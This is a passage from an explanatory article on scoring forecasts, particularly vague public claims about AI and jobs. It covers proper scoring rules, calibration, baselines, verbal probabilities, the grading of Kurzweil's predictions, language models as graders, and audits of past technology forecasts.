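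Taggart and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 products that break down after six months on average. They compared a forecaster who used good information correctly with one who had the same information but always expected breakdowns too early. When they scored only the products that had broken within four months, about a fifth of them, the second forecaster had the better average CRPS, 0.24 against 0.32 (lower is better). When they scored every product up to a cut-off of six months, using only the part of each forecast before the cut-off, the first forecaster did better, with 0.23 against 0.28.

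The cut-off can still change the ranking when every forecaster is flawed. In the same simulation, a forecaster who always expected breakdowns too late beat a better-calibrated but less informed one at six months and narrowly lost at twelve. Anyone scoring AI predictions should therefore fix the checking dates in advance or report results for several dates.

Taggart and colleagues also prove that no rule can fairly score a forecast of the average date before all the outcomes are in. The average depends on how the forecaster spreads probability over the years after the cut-off, which nobody can check yet. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, doesn't have this problem. It also works for an event that may never happen, since a forecaster's probabilities can level off below 100 per cent.

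Public predictions usually start on different dates, so scorers will have followed some for ten years and others for two. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) deals with unequal follow-up, which is routine in medical studies. In its simplest version, which is logarithmic, the forecaster's score depends on the probability given to the date of the event or, if the event has not happened, on the probability given to its not having happened yet. At the end of year three in the example, the early forecaster had left 40 per cent for "not yet" and the late one 80 per cent, so their log losses are 0.92 and 0.22.

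Some older methods fill in the missing outcome using the forecaster's own probabilities, and Jonkers and colleagues found that these can rank a worse forecast above the correct one. Their own method assumes that follow-up stops for reasons unrelated to when the event will happen. This assumption could fail for AI predictions, since a statistical office might drop an occupation because it had shrunk, or a journalist might stop checking a prediction once it looked hopeless.

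A speaker who says only that something has a 70 per cent chance of happening within five years has not said how that chance is spread over the period. The scorer can assume that the chance is the same every year, which makes it about 21 per cent a year and 38 per cent by the end of year two. But the speaker may have expected nothing until year five, so any early score tests the assumption as much as the forecast. The assumption is more useful for checking updates. If nothing has happened after two years, it implies a 51 per cent chance for the remaining three. A speaker who still says 70 per cent for the original deadline must either have expected the event late or have seen news since then that made it seem more likely.

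### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Brier's paper included an early check of calibration, using 85 forecasts of rain. It rained only half the time when the forecaster gave rain a chance of 80 per cent or more, and 7 per cent of the time when the forecaster gave it less than 20 per cent. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

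Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery say forecasts should be as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on few outcomes, while staying calibrated.

The average Brier score combines the two qualities, and scorers can separate them by grouping forecasts that stated the same probability. MacKay gives the formula as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, where lower scores are better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the groups separate events that happened from those that didn't. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error.

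Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events an 80 per cent chance and another 50 a 20 per cent chance, and 30 of the first group and 10 of the second happen. The overall rate is 40 per cent, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Events happened 60 per cent of the time in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, each 20 points from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The forecasts were 20 points too high for the first group and exactly right for the second, so the calibration error is the average of 0.2² and 0, or 0.02. The Brier score is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22. If the forecaster had said 60 per cent for the first group, the score would have been 0.20.

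### Baselines and difficulty

A Brier score of 0.22 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A skill score gives the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed, which for scores where lower is better is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score). Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. Brier's paper contains ten rain forecasts that score 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill score was 55 per cent.

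The choice of baseline can determine how skilled a forecaster appears. In the adoption example, the forecaster with the wide range of 10 to 30 per cent shows 77 per cent skill against a "no change" baseline, which predicts 10 per cent and misses by eight points. Her skill drops to 7 per cent against a "trend continues" baseline, which predicts 16 per cent and misses by two points. Beating "no change" is not much of an achievement for something that is already spreading, such as AI use in business.

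For yes-or-no questions, a common baseline is always saying 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. For predictions of dramatic change, this baseline is far too easy to beat. If one in ten such predictions comes true, a person who says 10 per cent every time will score 0.09 on average and show 64 per cent skill without knowing anything about any particular prediction. The base rate is a better baseline, but scorers should set it beforehand, since forecasters could not have known the rate that later emerged.

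Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though with the Brier skill score, what a forecaster can gain by stating a probability they don't believe becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. MacKay argues that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events, because dividing by a small baseline score also magnifies small differences between forecasters.

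That is a serious problem for AI predictions, because experts choose which questions to answer. Scores usually depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven language models as forecasters and finds that the question accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5 per cent. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but the gap is very large.

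The simplest remedy is to compare people only on questions they all answered. When people answered different questions, a scorer can compare each forecast with other people's answers to the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the crowd's Brier score from each forecast's, using the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people as the crowd's forecast. Metaculus has a version based on the log score, which compares each forecast with the geometric mean of everyone else's.

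The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more elaborate adjustment for ForecastBench, its continuing test of how well language models predict events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the adjustment in *How well can large language models predict the future?* If a question comes from a prediction market, they use the market's own score as the question's difficulty. For other questions, they estimate difficulty from how all the forecasters did. The adjusted score is the raw score minus the question's difficulty plus the average difficulty. If the average is 0.15, a score of 0.30 on a question with difficulty 0.35 becomes 0.10, and a score of 0.05 on a question with difficulty 0.02 becomes 0.18. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster did better after the adjustment despite having the worse raw score.

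The adjustment depends on overlap between the questions that forecasters answered. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that one leading model shared no questions with the superforecasters, who took part in July 2024, so the two can be compared only through other models. Good Judgment makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The objection applies equally to comparing a 2016 prediction about radiologists with a 2025 prediction about office work, because hardly anyone made both.

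### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70 per cent chance, and those odds are exactly right. She should expect seven to happen, but about 15 per cent of the time five or fewer will, and she will look overconfident. If the true chance of each event is only 50 per cent, seven or more will still happen about 17 per cent of the time, and an overconfident forecaster will look well calibrated or even cautious.

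Comparing two people takes many more questions. MacKay considers a forecaster who is 10 percentage points off on every question and a rival who knows the true probabilities, all close to one half. The worse forecaster still wins 16 per cent of the time over 100 questions, and 2 per cent of the time over 400. MacKay's rule of thumb is that when two people's probabilities typically differ by about 10 percentage points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes one is better. He won his department's contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, and thinks he was probably lucky.

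Detecting small differences between forecasters takes a very large number of predictions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a design for testing AI forecasting agents, calculates that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to distinguish a good agent from the consensus of a prediction market. Bastani and colleagues rank a model only after it has 50 days of forecasts. Early results can still be misleading on the preliminary board that ForecastBench keeps for newcomers. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median there in March 2026, but that three had dropped below it by mid-April as more questions resolved.

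Most people who make public predictions about AI's social effects have made only a handful with clear outcomes. That is enough to show that a 99 per cent forecast was badly wrong, but too few to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI usually aren't. If a cheap and reliable AI agent arrives sooner than expected, business adoption, spending on data centres and layoffs in call centres may all exceed their forecasts. If progress stalls, all three may fall short.

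Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each of ten events has a 90 per cent chance of happening if progress is fast and a 50 per cent chance if it is slow. A forecaster who can't tell which is coming should say 70 per cent for each, as before. But the chance that five or fewer come true is 31 per cent, rather than the 15 per cent for independent events. Adding questions doesn't help much, because they all depend on the same pace of progress. A hundred such questions test whether 70 per cent was right on average about as well as five independent ones.

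*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) advises question writers to choose outcomes that are as uncorrelated as possible, so that nobody benefits too much from one lucky call. Researchers who study AI's effects can't fully follow that advice because all their questions involve AI. But they can choose outcomes in different industries and countries, and collect forecasts in several years, since a surprise in one year may not recur in the next. They can also count related questions as a group. If an expert answers twenty questions about 2030 in one survey and assumes rapid progress throughout, the accuracy of all twenty answers depends largely on that assumption.

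## Scoring vague claims that state no probability

The Brier score and similar scoring rules don't work on most public claims about AI, so forecasting researchers usually leave those claims out. The resulting record covers only careful speakers, although loosely worded claims are often the ones that reach employers and students. The alternative is to interpret vague claims by a method that other people can repeat and challenge.

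### A procedure

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes such a method for the loosely worded forecasts in intelligence reports. The steps below adapt it to claims with several plausible meanings.

1. Copy the exact words, with the date and the sentences around them. Headlines can turn "could" into "will".
2. Split compound claims into separate statements in the original wording, and note which ones depend on each other.
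3. List the reasonable readings of each statement before looking up any outcome. A reading is reasonable if an ordinary listener at the time could have taken the words that way. What the speaker says years later about the intended meaning doesn't count.
4. For each reading, fix a measure, a data source, a date and the line between true and false.
5. Ask several readers what probability the words convey, whatever they believe themselves. Ask other people whether the event happened, without showing them the claim or telling them who made it.
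6. Report the result for every reading, and the share of statements that the judges could not settle.

Lehner and colleagues kept the original wording even when it was very vague, and let the judges decide whether an event was too unclear to rate. Listing a claim's possible readings before rating it takes more work, but it shows where judges disagree about the facts and where they disagree only about what the words mean.

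### Five readings of "take over"

The invented statement from January 2021, "AI will take over customer service within five years", came due in January 2026. It makes a single claim, so it doesn't need splitting. A listener could have taken "take over" to mean that most of the jobs would disappear, that staff numbers would start to fall, that most firms would use AI to deal with customers, or that AI would handle most enquiries without human help.

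The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,833,250 customer service representatives in the US in May 2020. *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 2,595,750 for May 2025, a fall of 8.4 per cent. To halve by the deadline, the occupation would have had to lose another 1.18 million people in eight months, so the reading that most of the jobs would go is false. The checkable version put a 30 per cent chance on a fall of more than half, which did not happen, so its Brier score is 0.09.

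The weaker reading is true on the same figures, since staff numbers did shrink. More than half of the decline came in the last year. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports a drop of 130,180, or 4.8 per cent, in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent.

Another official series, FRED's *Employed full time*, which draws on a survey of households, shows the opposite trend. The number of full-time representatives rose 3.5 per cent, from 1.863 million in 2021 to 1.928 million in 2025. The result depends heavily on the starting year, because the series peaked at 2.157 million in 2023 and then fell 10.6 per cent by 2025.

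The employer count includes part-time staff, which explains some of the gap between the two series. The Bureau introduced a new estimation method with the May 2021 figures, according to a notice on its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* page, so the 2020 and 2025 counts are not strictly comparable. The May 2025 figure also pools six rounds of answers going back to November 2022, so it is slow to reflect a sudden change. These problems are serious when measuring a fall of 8 per cent but hardly matter for a fall of 50 per cent.

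Employment counts can't settle the readings about firms and enquiries. For firms, a scorer needs a representative survey taken close to January 2026, and has to decide whether a chatbot on one web page counts as using AI and whether a large company counts for more than a small one. If an industry has one company of 10,000 people that uses AI and 99 companies of ten people that don't, 1 per cent of its firms use AI, but they employ 91 per cent of its workers. For enquiries, the scorer has to decide whether a customer who gave up on the chatbot counts as an enquiry closed without a human. Both readings stay unresolved without a survey that answers these questions, and a figure from a company that sells the software or from a single firm that uses it is not enough.

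| Reading of "take over" | Line for "true" | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the jobs go | Employer count falls by more than half | Down 8.4 per cent, 2020 to 2025 | False |
| Staff numbers shrink | Employer count falls | Down 8.4 per cent, 2020 to 2025 | True |
| Full-time staff numbers shrink | Household survey count falls | Up 3.5 per cent, 2021 to 2025 | False |
| Most firms use AI for customers | More than half of firms in a representative survey | Employment data cannot show this | Unresolved |
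| AI finishes most enquiries | More than half of contacts closed without a human | Employment data cannot show this | Unresolved |

The full-time reading is the least natural of the five, and a scorer could fairly drop it if they decided to before anyone saw the numbers. The "true" verdict also doesn't establish the cause. In its outlook for *Customer Service Representatives*, the Bureau expects automation to reduce demand, but it lists self-service tools, social media and mobile applications, not all of which involve AI. It projects a further decline of only 5 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

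### Turning words into numbers

A scorer also has to infer a probability for the January 2021 statement from its wording, which can be unreliable. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis at the CIA, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

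Kent proposed that "almost certain" should always mean about 93 per cent, "probable" 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7, each with a margin of between 5 and 12 points. Many analysts resisted, and Kent called them "poets".

Leaving such words undefined can have serious consequences. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts how US military planners gave a plan about a 30 per cent chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in a report only that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

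Experiments have found the same spread with more common words. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom in which people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. If an event forecast as "likely" doesn't happen, the forecast's Brier score is 0.64 when "likely" is read as 80 per cent but only 0.09 when it is read as 30 per cent, and lower scores are better.

Lehner and colleagues dealt with differences between readers by averaging their estimates. They extracted 237 predicted events from 14 documents about terrorism and about politics in the Middle East and Africa. The documents came from two private publishers and the US intelligence agencies. Three to six experienced readers wrote down the probability that each document seemed to convey for each of its events. One reader's numbers averaged 71 per cent and another's 62, but they mostly agreed on which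 events the documents treated as more likely.

Separate judges then researched whether each event had happened. They saw only a description of the event in the past tense, so they didn't know what the document had predicted. When two judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. Judges were bound to disagree about some events, such as whether outside actors had been a "major driver" of violence in Iraq. Readers took the document to mean there was an 83 per cent chance that they would not be. One judge decided that they had been and the other could not say, so the forecast was scored as a bad miss because of one person's idea of "major".

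The judges settled 187 of the events. On average, the inferred probabilities were 11 percentage points away from how often the events happened. Of the 51 events that readers had put at about 90 per cent, 41 (80 per cent) happened. Overall, the inferred probabilities were about as well calibrated as those that political experts had stated directly in earlier research.

The average gap between probability and outcome looked much worse. It was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for always saying 50 per cent. Lehner and colleagues attributed this to analysts leaving out the obvious and writing mostly about things they thought would happen. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts near 75 per cent would have an average gap of about 0.37. Commentators on AI select their claims in a similar way, since few give interviews about changes they don't expect. Calibration is therefore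 a fairer test of a collection of public claims than the average gap.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 verbal forecasts without guessing at their meanings, because analysts in one Canadian government unit had attached numbers to them in internal drafts, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely" and 9 in 10 for "almost certain". The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was too little confidence.

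These results show that people can forecast well in words when they share a fixed scale. They don't show what the government's readers understood, because the finished reports left the numbers out. People who make claims about AI rarely record the numbers behind their words, so a scorer usually knows only how readers interpret the words. A scorer can try asking the speaker for a number, but has to do it straight away. Lehner and colleagues expected forecasters to remember "a fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't.

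Readers' own opinions can also affect the probabilities they infer from a text. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used inferred probabilities to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market. A commentary, *Too soon to tell*, objected that these probabilities closely tracked the readers' personal forecasts, which makes it doubtful that they measured what the reports conveyed. Some correlation is expected because a persuasive report changes its readers' minds. A scorer can check for the problem by collecting personal forecasts before the readers see the text, and by including people with no view on the subject.

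In the customer-service statement, "will" has to be turned into a probability. Lehner's readers seldom treated even flat assertions as certain. Three of them gave probabilities of 70, 90 and 95 per cent to the assertion that Syria would provide a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists. If readers took "AI will take over customer service" as 85 per cent, the Brier score would be 0.72 if the statement meant that most of the jobs would go, and 0.02 if it meant that staff numbers would shrink. The choice between these meanings changes the score far more than any plausible choice of probability for "will".

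### "Could", "may" and "up to"

The forecast "AI could take over customer service within five years" can't be proved wrong, because if it doesn't happen, the speaker only said that it could. "May" and "might" have the same problem. Mandel and Barnes found that about 16 per cent of the unconditional forecasts in the intelligence reports they studied had no numerical probability because the analysts had used words like these, which the unit considered too imprecise to translate. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts could be coded.

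As a check on their results, Mandel and Barnes counted every "could" and "might" as 50 per cent, which raised the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097. That is a reasonable way to test whether omitting these claims made the analysts look more accurate, but it is a poor general rule, because people often use "could" for dangers they consider remote. Under this rule, someone who says an unlikely disaster "could" happen scores 0.25 if it doesn't, whereas a stated 5 per cent would score 0.0025. It is better to leave such claims out of the average, publish how many there were, and treat a speaker who makes mostly such claims as having no track record.

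Claims that use "up to" are vague in a different way but should get no more credit. The claim that AI will replace "up to 30 per cent" of jobs is false only if it replaces more than 30 per cent, so it would be true if AI replaced 2 per cent or none. Most listeners, however, take the figure as an estimate.

Conditional claims, such as "if companies adopt these tools, half of call-centre jobs will go", should be scored only if the condition comes true. Lehner and colleagues left out conditional forecasts, and so did Mandel and Barnes, who found that such forecasts made up 15 per cent of the judgments in the reports they studied.

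### How much the judge matters

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a useful test because he published many dated predictions and then graded them himself. His late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

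In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the same set of predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people Armstrong recruited produced one set of ratings, and a group from the volunteering website Youtopia produced another.

| Judge | Statements | True or nearly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, an earlier count | 108 | 94 per cent |
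| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86 per cent |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42 per cent |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30 per cent |

Much of the gap comes from how Kurzweil read his own words. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small iPods as pins. He counted a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye as correct because some existed, arguing that he had never said they would be common. He also counted predictions that were a few years late as "essentially correct" because, he said, he had been forecasting decades, not single years. Each reading has some merit, but he chose them after the outcomes were known, and they all favoured him.

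Kurzweil's complaint that his critics picked out his failures is also partly fair. He cited one who listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones. Armstrong avoided this problem by having volunteers grade the whole list, but the volunteers could still make mistakes. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that some volunteers might not have known how far certain technologies had spread.

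The count depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, then complained that the second was too easy to deserve a point. Kurzweil gets half marks if the sentence is split and none if it is treated as one prediction. Armstrong concluded that even 30 per cent was far better than chance, but he conceded that he had no good way to establish a chance rate, so the figures can't show how much skill the predictions took.

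Luu's *Futurist predictions* gave Kurzweil a score of 7 per cent. Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia that an admiring article had cited for the 86 per cent figure. Armstrong graded a different list, so the gap between the two results doesn't reflect strictness alone.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. About half of their 3,078 verdicts were an outright "false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. They disagreed most over the claim that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue", because Kurzweil hadn't named a country or defined "rarely". Armstrong had told them to judge the world as it was in 2019. This mattered for predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be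 remote, which looked false in 2019 but true a few months later, when the pandemic closed schools and offices.

### Language models as graders

Having several people grade hundreds of statements is slow. The consultancy Arb Research spent about eight person-weeks auditing predictions by three science-fiction writers. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer (2025) worked with the forecasting organisation Sage to try to automate two parts of the job, finding predictions and scoring them, with OpenAI's language models.

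Spicer gave the models a newspaper article by one of the writers, Isaac Asimov, and compared the results with Arb's. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions across runs, even with its settings fixed to reduce randomness. The reasoning model o1 was more consistent, extracting 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had listed. It seems to have merged some of the missing ones with others and skipped two about birth rates because its instructions limited it to technology.

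The model scored the matched predictions on Arb's scale, which has grades for right, ambiguous and wrong, and gave 7 of the 10 the same grade as the humans did. It therefore matched Arb on both the prediction and its grade for only half of Arb's list. With so few cases, the underlying rate of agreement on matched predictions could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the 7 out of 10 doesn't show how well the method would work on a new text. For comparison, the two human coders used by Mandel and Barnes agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts they both graded, though they used different categories and the statements were clearer.

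When a model disagrees with a human grader, the human may have been too lenient. Spicer's models were generally harsher than Arb. More usefully, a model can write down its reason for every grade, so a reader can see whether it took "common" to mean "most people have one" or "shops sell them". It can also grade a claim under every interpretation on a list, which few volunteers would have the patience to do.

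Hindsight can bias both kinds of grader, because people who know how things turned out may read the original words as more or less confident than they sounded at the time. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by having readers interpret three documents before the events fell due and eleven afterwards. The two sets of inferred probabilities were about equally well calibrated. Those made beforehand were somewhat better at separating events that happened from those that didn't, whereas hindsight would have favoured those made afterwards. However, the two groups of documents covered different years, and the early group included one on Sudan that readers took to be calling 14 events very unlikely, none of which happened. Lehner and colleagues recommended adding uninformed readers in future.

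It is harder to hide the outcome from a language model. Recent training text probably covers it, and for someone as famous as Kurzweil or Asimov, the text may also include other people's verdicts on the prediction. Removing the name may not help if the model recognises the passage. For recent claims about AI, a scorer can ask an archived model, trained before the deadline, what probability the words convey. A newer model with access to current statistics can then judge the outcome from only a past-tense description of the predicted event. People would still need to grade a random sample without seeing the models' answers, to find out how often the models are wrong.

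## How often past technology forecasts came true, and base rates for "within five years"

Several groups have graded large sets of old technology forecasts, and their results can supply a base rate for new claims. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, hit rates run from 14 to 76 per cent, which is too wide a range to use without knowing what each group counted as a hit.

### The main audits

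In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate how accurate each forecast had been. About 45 per cent had come true. The panel rated pervasive business use of computers highly and human hibernation very low. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, while no other field got much above half. Albright attributed this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

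Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than that. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with that person in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers whether they meant something weaker. They must have put the main list above 83 per cent, though, because they gave odds of up to five to one on for a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with a lower limit of five to one against. Giving 90 per cent to all 100 items when 45 come true gives an average Brier score of 0.45, whereas saying 50 per cent every time would have scored a better 0.25.

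The US Defense Department paid a consultancy, the Tauri Group, for a much larger audit. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports on its first round, which covered 310 verified forecasts. A forecast counted as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent for longer ones.

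Fye and colleagues tested nine features that might explain a forecast's accuracy, and only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. Numerical methods were the most accurate overall and were better than experts at predicting when something would happen, but expert judgement most often named events that eventually happened. An expert who says something will happen "within five years" may well be right that it will happen but wrong about the timing.

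A second round followed in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, a forum post that summarises the results, reports that short-term forecasts were again more accurate than long-term ones, and that forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion. Forecast dates were more often too late than too early. However, this finding covers only events that have happened, since the date error can't be measured for the rest, so it is weak evidence that things will happen sooner than forecasters say.

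*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30 per cent rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead, this time including population and the economy. Her team took the forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and 35 per cent of the 435 they verified succeeded. The rate was 41 per cent for population, 37 per cent for technology and 18 per cent for the economy. The economy may be harder to predict, but more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which generally did worse than trend analysis. Of the forecasts based on expert judgement, 16 per cent succeeded, but all 61 came from one 1964 RAND study, so the figure is weak evidence about experts as a group.

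Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that longer-range forecasts were no less likely to come true. The success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 and 36 per cent beyond 20. The allowance for timing errors helps long forecasts, since it grows from three years either side at ten years to nine at 30. But Fye and colleagues used the same allowance and still found a steep drop, so the choice of documents probably matters too.

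The highest rate comes from Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including one novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to grade them with partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Statements about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles, a split similar to Albright's. They published in 2018, so some of the misses could still have come true by 2020.

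Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if a tested system, a commercial product or an experimental deployment existed anywhere in the world by 2020. They wanted to judge the technology separately from purchasing decisions, because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment. Their audit therefore tests capability, not adoption or effect. Their rule also doesn't penalise forecasts for being too pessimistic. If someone predicted in 1996 that a device would exist in 2020 and it went on sale in 2005, the forecast would be a success under their rule but a miss under the 30 per cent rule, which accepts only 2013 to 2027.

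A 2011 study by Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 scenarios for mental health care that a panel had considered in 1981. The panel had expected nine to happen and nine not to, and it was right about 13. Guessing by coin toss would give at least 13 correct answers about 5 per cent of the time.

| Audit | Forecasts graded | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
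| Albright | 100 | 33 | Panel's average rating "Okay" or better | 45 per cent |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 in all | Up to 10 | Event within 30 per cent of the horizon | 38–39 per cent |
| Fye and colleagues | | 11 or more | Same | 14 per cent |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Same | 35 per cent |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 29 | A working system somewhere by the date | 76 per cent (average score) |
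| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 | 30 | Scenario did or did not happen, as predicted | 72 per cent |

Some audits choose cases in a way that favours success. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that ECRI, a healthcare research institute, had reviewed its own forecasts and found that 75 per cent of the early ones were still sound when the technologies reached routine care. That test leaves out technologies that never reached routine care, where the worst misses would be.

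### Forecasts with probabilities and a baseline

None of these audits could use a proper scoring rule, because the forecasters hadn't given probabilities. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* uses a small set of forecasts that included them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about changes to national borders.

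| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other respondents | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other respondents | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

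Subject expertise helped people forecast the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. At five years, specialists on nuclear weapons did no better than a rule of always predicting no change. Their advantage appeared at 10 and 25 years, once Pakistan, India and North Korea had tested weapons.

In the same data, when specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 per cent, they were right 77 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for other respondents. On borders, specialists were right 76 per cent of the time and other respondents 73 per cent.

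These rates overstate how reliable claims about AI are likely to be. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving events with known warning signs, and they acknowledge that their questions were easy and the period was calm. The samples were also small, respondents spent about a minute on each country, and the answer scale went up in steps of ten points, so 65 per cent of answers were zero. Still, the study is evidence that some things can be forecast 25 years ahead.

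### The dispute over futurists

People who have assessed famous futurists have reached opposite verdicts from similar evidence. Arb Research, the consultancy whose grading Spicer tried to automate, searched 475 files covering about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It graded their predictions for accuracy and for difficulty, on a five-point scale from things people already knew to things no trend pointed to. Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke had a similar rate, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35 per cent right, and some of those were as safe as predicting that nobody would travel through time.

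The foundation that commissioned Mullins's 2018 audit also commissioned this one. Its co-chief executive had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century, and wanted to know whether the record of past futurists was bad enough to undermine such claims. He concluded that the record looks "fine", calling the three writers collectively mediocre but not hopeless. He also argued that forecasts about advanced AI deserve more trust because people have put far more work into them.

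Luu, who gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Several others had made too few checkable predictions to score. Luu blamed their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. People with deep knowledge of a field did much better. The software engineer Steve Yegge, for instance, got about half of his predictions right. But Luu picked these people from memory and admitted that this could bias the comparison.

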